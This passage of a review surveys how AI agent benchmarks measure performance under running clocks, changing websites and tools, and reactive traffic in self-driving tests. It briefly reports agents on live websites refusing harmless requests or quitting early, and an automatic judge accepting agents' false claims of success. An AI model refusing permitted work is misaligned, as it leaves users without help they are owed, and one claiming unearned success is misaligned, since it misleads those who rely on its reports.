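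The events in this split also follow from the agent's earlier actions, such as sending an invitation. They test whether the agent can handle other people's responses more than whether it can keep up with changes it didn't cause.

Comparing Noise with Execution has a similar problem, since the Noise split draws on several kinds of scenario. In this split, tools fail at random or change the form of input they need, and irrelevant messages arrive. Froger and colleagues also ran a better test, which kept the scenarios the same and varied the amount of noise. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest level. The small differences may be due to chance, because the same model scored 27.7% at the default level in the main results, but the drop to 8.1% is too large to dismiss as chance. However, the test increased tool failures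 and unexpected events together, so it can't separate their effects, and failing tools would be a problem in a static environment too.

### Games with a running clock

Simple games let researchers control the speed of the environment precisely. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used a road-crossing game, a cooking game with a scripted partner, and Snake. Each game moved forward one step after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent had chosen a move. Each agent received a score between 0 and 1, averaged across the games.

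A planning agent with no limit on its thinking time scored 0.92 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when each step lasted 4,000. In Snake, it steered into a wall because the snake kept moving while the agent planned. A reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, handled shorter steps well. However, its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became more complicated, because it went for nearby food and trapped itself.

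Wen and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a system called AgileThinker. One model plans without interruption while a second, faster one reads the unfinished plan and chooses each move. AgileThinker scored 0.90 at the slowest speed and 0.58 at the fastest. They repeated the test with a real clock and six minutes per step. Even with that much time, the planning agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 on the three games, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89.

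These experiments compare ways of building an agent from DeepSeek's models, so they provide little evidence about how different models would rank. A newer paper, *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), does compare models, using a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. Two copies of the same model played together on 110 bombs with one puzzle each. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 9.5% when the clock kept running while the models generated text and 24.4% when it was paused during that time.

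The ranking also changed. With the clock running, Gemini 3 Flash came first with 14.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12.7% and GPT-5.2 with 8.2%. With the clock stopped, Sonnet scored 39.1%, GPT-5.2 38.2% and Gemini only 20.9%. Gemini's lead over Sonnet with the clock running was only two bombs, but it trailed Sonnet by 20 bombs with the clock stopped.

Stopping the clock also made the players take turns instead of acting at the same time. The effect of time pressure could have been larger if the models had used extended reasoning. Parekh and colleagues turned it off after early trials in which models often used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute.

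### How much speed would help

*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested whether slow responses still hold back a leading model in late 2026. It ran the same tasks at several speeds with Astra, a model from OpenAI, at a high reasoning setting called xHigh. The last column of the table applies the stale-plan model to these results, with λt chosen to match the scores at normal speed and with the environment paused:

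| Speed of the environment | Measured pass rate | Stale-plan model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 9% |
| One quarter | 17% | 44% |
| One sixteenth | 48% | 66% |
| One sixty-fourth | 57% | 73% |
| Paused | 75% | 75% |

The tasks stayed the same, so the 66-point difference between the first and last rows is due to timing. Slowing the environment helped less than the stale-plan model predicts, probably because the model uses a single rate of change for every task. If some tasks change much faster than others, a moderate slowdown is enough only for the slower ones. *Gym-Anything-RT* also raises the possibility that some tasks are difficult whenever the environment changes, however slowly.

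Slowing the environment by a factor of four gives an agent roughly as much extra time as making the agent four times faster. On these tasks, even a model sixteen times faster would therefore still score about 27 points lower than it does in a paused environment. More reasoning still helped when there was enough time for it. At one sixty-fourth of normal speed, Astra scored 57% at its xHigh reasoning setting and 42% at its low setting.

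### When the clock makes little difference

Letting time pass while an agent thinks does not always lower its score. In *LongBusBench* (2026), AI systems manage buses by choosing the control program that the buses follow. The standard test pauses the simulation while the system thinks. When the simulation kept running, the average wait under the best system rose from 424.9 to 437.9 seconds, a 3% increase that could be due to chance. The wait rose 2.4% under one other system and fell 0.2% under another, and the ranking of all five systems stayed the same.

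The stale-plan model helps to explain why. The systems usually responded in less than a minute, while the simulation updated its control only every five minutes. The buses kept following the previous program until a new decision arrived, so a delay made the service slightly outdated but didn't stop it. Many business processes are probably more like this bus simulation than like Snake.

Results also depend on how testers define the clock. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) offers three clocks: one measures the real time a model takes, one counts the tokens it generates, and one stops while the model thinks. Real time is the most relevant to a company with deadlines, but the score reflects the provider's servers as well as the model. Counting tokens removes the effect of hardware, but it also removes real differences in speed. Wen and colleagues warn that comparing models this way may be unfair because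 they divide text into tokens differently.

In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), each turn of a simulated workday takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is running. An agent that misses a deadline has therefore done things in the wrong order or misjudged what mattered. But the clock advances by the same amount whether a model thinks for ten minutes or answers at once, so such a test can't reveal the problem that GPT-5 had on Gaia2.

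If benchmarks ran the same tasks at several speeds, companies could look up the results for the speed closest to their own setting. Few do this yet, and a comparison in *The World Won't Wait* (2026) lists Gaia2 among those that don't.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Gaia2's best-known scores are now more than a year old, and a June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entries after September 30, 2025. When Meta introduced the platform, *ARE* (2025) predicted rapid progress on the benchmark as a whole, but predicted that the time-based scenarios would need something beyond larger-scale training.

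Some newer results come from Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, who tested three models on 32 scenarios from each of four splits. These are their scores with a simple loop like the one Meta used:

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.4% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5% | 37.5% | 28.1% |

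All three did much better on Time than any model in Meta's results, where the highest score was 8.5%. They did so without matching the best Execution scores from 2025, which suggests that fast models have narrowed the gap. But with 32 scenarios, each Time score has a standard error of about 8 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, the version before V3.2, also scored only 1.9% on Meta's leaderboard, and a 20-point gain from one version to the next is suspiciously large. Differences in the choice of scenarios, server speed or clock handling could account for some of it.

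Gemini 3 Flash's Time score rose to 37.5% under a different system, in which a coordinating model hands out parts of the task to other agents that can stop partway to ask for new instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score stayed at 28.1%. Feng and colleagues also trained a small coordinating model, Qwen3.5-9B, on examples and on feedback from its own runs. Its Time score rose from 10.0% to 31.3%, and its Execution score rose from 31.3% to 43.8%. The gap between the two splits shrank from about 21 points to 12.5, although their tasks still differ.

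The clearest evidence that training can help comes from games. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a road. They added three changes to ordinary training, one after another. First, they let the clock run during training. They then showed the model new observations while it was still thinking, and finally they started with a slow clock and sped it up gradually. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that each version earned on familiar Snake tasks, with a shorter step meaning less time to think:

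| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clock stopped | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Clock running | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations during thinking | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The errors show that the model with all three changes had learned to adjust how long it thought to the situation. On a Frogger task outside the training, the model with ordinary training lost every game at the fastest speed because a car hit it while it was thinking. Another version, which had to answer within each step, was never late but made a fatal move in 76% of games. The model with all three changes won 69% of games, lost 19% by being late and 12% through bad moves.

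So some of the weakness comes from training models in environments that pause while they work, and that part can be corrected. The correction was incomplete even in these games. When Schneider and colleagues cut the length of a step from 400 tokens to 50, the fully trained model lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. They also tested only one small model on simple games, and measured time in tokens. Their method requires control over the speed of the environment, which is easy in a simulation but not in the physical world.

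## Environments that have changed since the test was built

Websites, software tools and code also change in the months and years after someone takes a fixed snapshot of them for a benchmark. An agent that did well on a copy of last year's online shop may face a redesigned checkout page on the live site, even if nothing changes during the run.

Tasks based on real websites go out of date quickly. Mind2Web, released in 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of these tasks expired within a year. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had recorded solutions that no longer matched the site. The 47% figure uses a broader definition than the 12% figure, so the two can't be combined to calculate how quickly tasks go out of date.

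### What a frozen environment can reward

A fixed starting point also lets an agent pass a test by repeating memorized actions. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with a "replay agent", a script of about one megabyte. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a successful run by a leading model, and the script repeated them in order without reading the screen.

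Suppose the original model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A script needs only one recorded success to replay, because the environment always starts in the same state and responds to the same clicks in the same way. A model that solves a fifth of its attempts at each task can therefore supply the recordings for a script that scores about 89%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over all tasks, is called pass@k, and some developers report it as a measure of ability.

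The script gains nothing on tasks that the model always solves or never solves. Its whole advantage comes from tasks that the model solves some of the time. These are the measured success rates:

| Benchmark | Original model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The original model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld, a set of smartphone tasks. D'Oro and colleagues used only 96 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, mainly because many of the others needed outside services they couldn't access or run reliably.

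DigiWorld was built to defeat this kind of script. It has 15 Android apps, including a bank and a food delivery service, and varies the task details, app data, visual theme and opening screen to give more than 3.2 million combinations. The script still completed tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place, but it failed almost all tasks that depended on the data.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a score on such a benchmark can't show whether an agent knew the sequence or worked it out. The leading models looked at the screen, and Claude solved 45.7% of the tasks in DigiWorld, where recordings were almost useless. Its higher score on OSWorld is weak evidence of memorization because the two benchmarks have different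 tasks.

DigiWorld also allows comparisons between versions that differ in only one respect. Claude's success rate rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points when only the visual theme changed, and by 17 when only the app's data changed. Part of this is chance, because random variation would make the average size of the difference greater than zero even if the change had no effect.

### The same tasks on redesigned websites

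*TimeWarp* isolates the effect of a redesign by running the same tasks, with the same data, on six versions of three websites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Most versions imitate a period of web design. The oldest may put the search box at the bottom of the page, and a more modern one interrupts shoppers with pop-up advertisements. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

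The effect of the redesigns on an AI agent depended on the input it received. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, scored between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the page's code, and between 2.6% and 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons and links.

Training on one version made agents worse at handling others. The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen-3 4B, which read a text outline of each page. In training, the model imitated a stronger model's successful runs.

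| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design, version 1, raised the agent's score on that version by one point but lowered its score on version 5 by nine, a drop that a test on version 1 alone would have missed. Training on five versions raised the score on the sixth, which the agent had never seen, from 23.0% to 29.7%. The agent trained on five versions also had about five times as many examples to learn from, so variety may not account for the whole gain. The models were small and their scores were low, so the results don't show how much a redesign would hurt a leading model's performance.

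### When tools and data formats change

Many agents use software tools, such as one that looks up an order, instead of web pages, and a company may add, change or withdraw these tools. Li and colleagues built a system that makes such changes automatically. It represents a shop as a network of pieces of data, such as customer numbers and order numbers, linked by the tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the network. The system then updates the tools and data formats to match, tests the new code and generates tasks for the new version.

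The original shop had 51 tools. Each line of development went through three changes, each building on the last. The system first added a capability, such as paying in installments. It then added shortcuts, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to everything the customer has bought. Finally, it removed some tools. Fifty such lines produced 200 versions of the shop, counting the starting point of each line, and 3,000 tasks. The table gives the share of task stages that each model completed:

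| Model | Original shop | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Li and colleagues compare the last version with the original shop and find that Qwen3 lost 22 points, more than any other model, while Gemini gained about 3. But the last version was made by removing tools from the one with shortcuts. All five models did worse than in that version, with drops ranging from 3 points for DeepSeek to 32 for GPT-5. After the removal, GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task, compared with 8.1 in the original shop, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

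The ranking also changed, with Qwen3 falling from first place to last. However, each version had its own tasks, so these differences combine the effect of the new tools with any difference in task difficulty. The agents in the table also had no record of earlier versions. A low score after a change may therefore mean that the new shop was harder to use, rather than that the agent kept using methods suited to the old one.

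Another experiment tested the effect of old habits more directly by giving agents either full records or summaries of their work in earlier versions. Most models then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and some completed less. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with full records but got worse with summaries, possibly because a summary leaves out which tools the advice depended on. If a company lets its agents build up notes, a software update could make some of those notes harmful.

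### Practice in altered environments

Altering an environment during practice might teach an agent more general habits than a fixed environment does. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by putting a layer of software around an existing environment. The layer can change how a task starts, what the agent sees and which actions it may take. For example, in a household task where the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk, the layer can hide the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it. The original scoring program still decides whether the agent succeeded.

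A language model watches the agent's attempts, looks for a weakness and writes an alteration that targets it. After practice, the system turns the agent's experience into short written advice, called skills. The agent then attempts new tasks in the original, unaltered environment with this advice available. The table gives average success rates over three runs:

| Benchmark | No skills | Skills from original environments | Skills from altered environments |
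|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 61.7% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| WebArena | 38.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| OfficeQA | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4% | 45.9% | 49.2% |

Skills from the original environments made little difference on four of the five benchmarks. Skills from altered environments did better on all five, with the largest gain, 9 points, on the less familiar half of ALFWorld. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the 2.7-point advantage was about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

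Huang and colleagues also trained a small model's weights in both kinds of environment. Training in the altered environments raised its success rate on familiar types of ALFWorld task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but its rate on unfamiliar types fell from 89.6% to 88.8%.

These results show that altered environments are useful for practice. The results are weaker evidence about how well agents cope with change, because the final tests took place in unaltered environments. The alterations also targeted each agent's weaknesses, and random changes might not have helped as much.

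### Copies of websites compared with live ones

Xue and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of a gap between web benchmarks and the real web. Several developers had reported success rates of about 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and four other agents completed about 30%.

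Both benchmarks use live websites, so the drop does not come from moving from frozen sites to live ones. Xue and colleagues give other reasons for it. WebVoyager's tasks are easier, and a simple program that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on the new test. WebVoyager's automatic judge also tended to accept false claims of success.

*WebHarbor* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It consists of working copies of 153 websites, including the 15 in WebVoyager. Four agents attempted tasks on the live WebVoyager sites and on the copies:

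| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

All four agents did better on the copies, but their ranking stayed the same. Four agents are too few to show whether rankings generally hold.

Outdated tasks could explain most of the gap. *WebHarbor* reports that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. If those tasks were typical and all counted as failures, Qwen3-VL-235B's 76.4% on the copies would fall to about 60% on the live sites, lower than its actual 66.4%. The same calculation gives 58% for GPT-5.1, close to its actual 55.9%. The copies may also be easier to use, since they replace features such as interactive maps with simpler versions. *WebForge* argues that controlled websites make agents look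 more robust than they are, because these sites lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

Training on copies of websites can still prepare an agent for the live web. In *WebHarbor*, a small agent trained only on copies averaged 75.8% on two live benchmarks, while an agent that started from the same model and trained on live websites averaged 70.6%. The second agent's figures came from an earlier paper, so the websites may have changed between the two tests. But the agent trained on copies also scored higher on WebArena's fixed sites, 28.8% to 20.4%. The copies included many tasks that required logging in or changing something on the site, which may have mattered more than whether the sites were live.

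Agents do much worse on some live tests. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job, across 144 live platforms. Its software blocked the final request, so no order or application went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, completing 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Both models score far higher on OSWorld and WebArena.

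The tasks are different, so the change from a controlled site to a live one is only one possible cause. In many failed runs, the agent reached the last step but never pressed the submit button. Other agents ran into bot defenses, refused harmless requests or gave up early. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and averaged only 13 tool calls per task across all runs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both.

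### Separating the causes of a lower score

When an agent does worse in a newer environment, it may have memorized the old test, it may be unable to handle the change, or the change may have made the task impossible. Each cause calls for a different check:

| Cause | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Memorized test content | Give the agent new tasks of equal difficulty in the old environment |
| Inability to adapt | Run the same tasks in both versions, after confirming that people can do them in each |
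| Broken tasks | Have a person attempt every task in the new version |

Suppose an agent solves 70% of the tasks on a saved snapshot of a website and 50% on the current site. Human testers find that 15% of the tasks are now impossible. Without those tasks, the agent's score on the current site is 50/85, or about 59%, so broken tasks account for about 9 points of the 20-point drop. If the agent scores 64% on new tasks in the old snapshot, memorization may account for another 6. That leaves about 5 points for the site's redesign. A 20-point drop on another benchmark could break down very differently.

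*TimeWarp* comes close to isolating the agent's own weakness, since people did equally well on all six versions. Training on version 1 made the agent worse on newer designs than it had been with no training, so its memory of the old design interfered with adapting to the new ones.

Broken tasks also occur in frozen environments. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the scoring program had rejected a correct result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

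On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 failures came from tasks broken by problems such as CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. WebArena avoided this problem by using frozen sites and had no broken tasks in the sample, but its scoring program wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they couldn't measure how often benchmarks pass an agent that should have failed.

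Failures caused by bot defenses are hard to classify. The task isn't broken in the usual sense, because a person can complete it, but the agent may fail without having made a mistake. A company that wants an agent to book appointments should count these failures, because the appointments don't get booked. A researcher comparing how well two models understand websites may want to exclude them. This choice can change a score a great deal, since *WebHarbor* found that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks.

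### What variation costs

Live websites keep changing, so nobody can repeat a test on them exactly. Zhang and colleagues keep videos, screenshots and network records so that others can still check their results. *RMSWeb* (2026) runs all the models it tests within the same period, which makes the comparison fairer.

Controlled variation makes it easier to compare models than uncontrolled variation does. DigiWorld can restore any of its combinations exactly, so two models can be tested on the same list. The main drawback is the number of runs. D'Oro and colleagues made 20 attempts at each of 387 types of task, or 7,740 per model, whereas a static benchmark might make one attempt at each. They estimate that this takes a few hours if many runs happen in parallel.

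Variation also makes it harder to say how certain a score is. In a simulation based on DigiWorld's results, D'Oro and colleagues calculated ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time. When they allowed only for differences between repeated attempts, the ranges contained it 17% of the time. Also allowing for differences between versions of the environment raised this to 56%, and adding the choice of tasks raised it to 95%. A developer who ignores these sources of error could conclude that one model is better when the models are effectively tied.

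The environments also take work to build and check. An automatic change can remove something a task needs or leave the task already completed. DigiWorld's software checks for both problems before any agent begins. Li and colleagues found that the tools were free of defects in 96.0% of their shop versions, but in only 86.7% of the versions of a smaller airline environment. Copying the 153 websites in *WebHarbor* took 57 contributors about five months, and the original sites will keep changing.

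## Other agents that are recorded and cannot react: evidence from self-driving cars

A benchmark can include other people by replaying recordings of them. Developers of self-driving cars have long tested software this way, because recorded traffic is plentiful and a mistake on a real road can be fatal. Their research is the longest-running source of evidence on what happens to scores when recorded drivers are replaced with drivers that react.

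Most of these tests evaluate the planner, the part of the software that sets the car's path for the next few seconds.

### One lane merge in three kinds of test

An open-loop test gives the planner a moment from a human's recorded drive, and the planner outputs a path. The test measures how far this path is from the one the human took. The planner never drives, since the next moment also comes from the recording.

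In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's path, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The test is non-reactive if the other cars follow their recordings, and reactive if a program makes them respond. The program is often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules that speeds a car up or slows it down based on its own speed and the car ahead.

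Suppose the tested car is in a lane that is about to end, and car B is slightly behind it in the next lane. In one recording, the human driver let B pass and merged behind it. In another, the human edged toward the next lane, B slowed down, and the human merged in front of it.

The open-loop test wrongly fails a planner that merges safely in front of B when the human merged behind it, because the two paths differ. It also wrongly passes a planner that drifts slightly off course, because the test puts the car back where the human was at each new moment, before the errors can add up.

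In the non-reactive test, a planner may crash if it merges in front of B when the human merged behind. A real driver would probably have slowed down, but the recorded B drives on, so this is another false failure. If B slowed down in the recording, it slows down at the same moment in the test, even if nothing in the planner's driving indicated a merge. The planner then passes the test by using a gap it did nothing to create.

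The reactive test has its own errors. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars don't respond to vehicles in adjacent lanes. If a planner edges over to signal that it needs a gap, they don't make room, and it may run out of road before it can merge. A planner that cuts in abruptly may avoid a crash because the IDM car behind brakes hard as soon as the planner's car is in its lane, whereas a real driver might react too late.

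### How the ranking changed in 2023

The nuPlan benchmark offers all three kinds of test and uses about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each closed-loop run lasts 15 seconds. The score, from 0 to 100, rewards progress, comfort and staying a safe number of seconds away from a collision. It drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues used nuPlan to question the belief that planners need machine learning to cope with varied traffic. Their PDM-Closed planner follows rules. It proposes several paths along the middle of its lane, simulates each one and picks the best. PDM-Open is a learned planner that receives the car's own motion and the route but no information about other road users. PDM-Hybrid combines the two approaches. The table shows how these and some earlier planners score on nuPlan's main set of about 1,100 scenes, according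 to Hagedorn and colleagues, who reran the reactive tests themselves:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Non-reactive | Reactive (IDM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 55 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 56 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 51 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 70 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| IDM as a planner | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |

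PDM-Open, which gets no information about traffic, came first in the open-loop test but last when it had to drive among recorded cars. PDM-Closed went from second-last to joint first. Letting the other cars react made much less difference, changing no planner's score by more than 5 points, so the open-loop test was misleading mainly because the planner never drove.

Some later planners lost more points when traffic became reactive. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating recorded drives, scored 90 in non-reactive traffic and 83 in reactive traffic. The paper's own planner, also called CaRL, learned by trial and error in the simulator and scored about 91 in both. In another case, an improvement looked larger in reactive traffic. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a planner called Plan-R1. The version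 with additional trial-and-error training was ahead by 3.4 points in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic.

### Replacing the rules with learned drivers

IDM is a crude model of a human driver. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced it with SMART, which learns from recordings to predict each vehicle's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Of the 13 planners they tested on the main set of scenes, 12 scored 2 to 8 points lower with SMART than with IDM, and one scored the same.

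The order of the planners is a separate matter. These rank correlations, calculated from the published scores, show how much it changed:

| Change in the test | Scenes | Planners | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop to non-reactive | Main set | 10 | −0.1 |
| Non-reactive to IDM | Main set | 13 | 0.97 |
| IDM to SMART | Main set | 13 | 0.99 |
| IDM to SMART | Hard scenes | 13 | 0.98 |
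| IDM to SMART | Lane changes in dense traffic | 13 | 0.44 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM distorts rankings, but their scores show this mainly in dense lane changes, which they tested in only ten scenes. In ordinary traffic, a company would have chosen nearly the same planner with either traffic model.

In the dense lane changes, the DTPP planner's score fell from 73 to 24 and CaRL's from 66 to 29. The simple IDM planner scored highest, at 53. Rule-based planners often did better by not changing lanes. According to *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scored 61 or 62 at every traffic density when IDM controlled the other cars. A decent score on a lane-change test therefore doesn't show that a planner can change lanes.

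Distelzweig and colleagues also found that the ranking of two similar planners depended on how the other cars responded. Their planner, BIBeR, works out how each driver would respond to the others, while SPDM assumes that other cars will hold their speed and direction. On 30 lane-change scenes with IDM traffic, SPDM scored 84.1 and BIBeR scored 81.2. With SMART traffic, BIBeR scored 70.0 and SPDM scored 63.4. A second version of BIBeR, which first filters its options using SPDM's assumption, scored 84.5 with IDM traffic, about level with SPDM. On these scenes, anticipating reactions gave a clear advantage only in SMART traffic.

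### How realistic the simulated drivers are

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores models of traffic. According to *ECoSim* (2026), each entry simulates 32 possible eight-second futures for every scene, with up to 128 road users in each. The challenge then uses those futures to estimate how likely the real outcome was, based on nine features that cover motion, interactions with others and use of the road. An entry loses points if a real car slowed down but few of its simulated versions did.

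The overall realism score runs from 0 to 1. Hagedorn and colleagues list scores of 0.62 for IDM and 0.76 for SMART. SUMO, an established rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

A model with a higher realism score can still be worse in other respects. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART scored 0.755, while drivers that had learned mostly by practising against copies of themselves scored up to 0.725, but the SMART version had more collisions. Some developers also train simulated drivers directly on the realism score, as *RLFTSim* (2026) does, which makes a high score weaker evidence of realism in general.

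A more basic limit is that the recordings show only how B responded to what the human driver did, not how B would have responded if the car had cut in sharply. A traffic model can therefore match the recordings well and still mispredict reactions to a new planner's unusual moves.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a different learned model, based on diffusion, a method that builds up movements by removing random noise. Only the cars most relevant to the tested car react, and the rest follow their recordings. These are the scores on nuPlan's hard scenes with each kind of traffic:

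| Planner | IDM | SMART | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Replay of the human driver | 69 | 64 | 86 |

The first two columns come from Hagedorn and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues got nearly the same results with IDM. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about 8 in the diffusion model's traffic, so the two learned models give opposite rankings.

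Both teams present their traffic as more realistic than IDM and have measurements to support this. The last row isn't enough to tell which is right, because a replayed human can't adjust when the simulated cars do something new. Good human driving could therefore score poorly even in perfectly realistic traffic. The replay's high score with the diffusion model may be partly due to the number of cars that still follow their recordings.

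The direction of the error depends on which mistakes the simulated drivers make. Drivers that leave large gaps and yield early raise the scores of pushy planners, while those that never make room lower the scores of planners that negotiate well. IDM does both, because it is cautious behind other cars but ignores cars beside it.

### Tests that a planner can pass without watching the traffic

Reactive traffic also adds little if a planner can do well without paying attention to it. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested this on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which the planner sees a scene once and commits to a four-second path. In its first version, the other cars follow their recordings. The score is:

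Score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N penalizes collisions that are the car's fault, D penalizes leaving the road, P is progress, T is time to collision and C is comfort. A planner that makes half the expected progress but has no other faults still scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 79%.

Löwens and colleagues replaced a planner's camera images with information stored from earlier drives past the same place. This information could include the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not which cars were there now. The planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. It reached 91.1 partly by driving more cautiously.

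In the second version of NAVSIM, the other cars react using IDM, and the planner without cameras again came close to the original. That planner did much worse on Bench2Drive, which has longer routes, 44 kinds of interactive situation and new camera images after every step. The length of a test and the situations in it can matter as much as whether the other cars react.

### Correlations between tests, and with the road

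A simpler test can still be useful if it predicts the results of a better one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared several tests with nuPlan's reactive score across 83 planners. Distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the reactive score, while the score from simulating a single planned path had a correlation of 0.83.

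Their own method raised the correlation to 0.89. It adds a second stage, in which the planner starts again from positions it might have reached after four seconds, using images that the testers generated in advance. Positions close to the end of its first path count most. But the results they were trying to predict came from IDM traffic, so the correlation can't show how well either test predicts driving among people.

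Another comparison, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive for eight planners. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, but its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45. *iPad* (2025) found a negative correlation for collision measures across 20 checkpoints from a planner's training. The paper suggests that this may be because the replayed cars can't avoid collisions that a responsive driver would have avoided.

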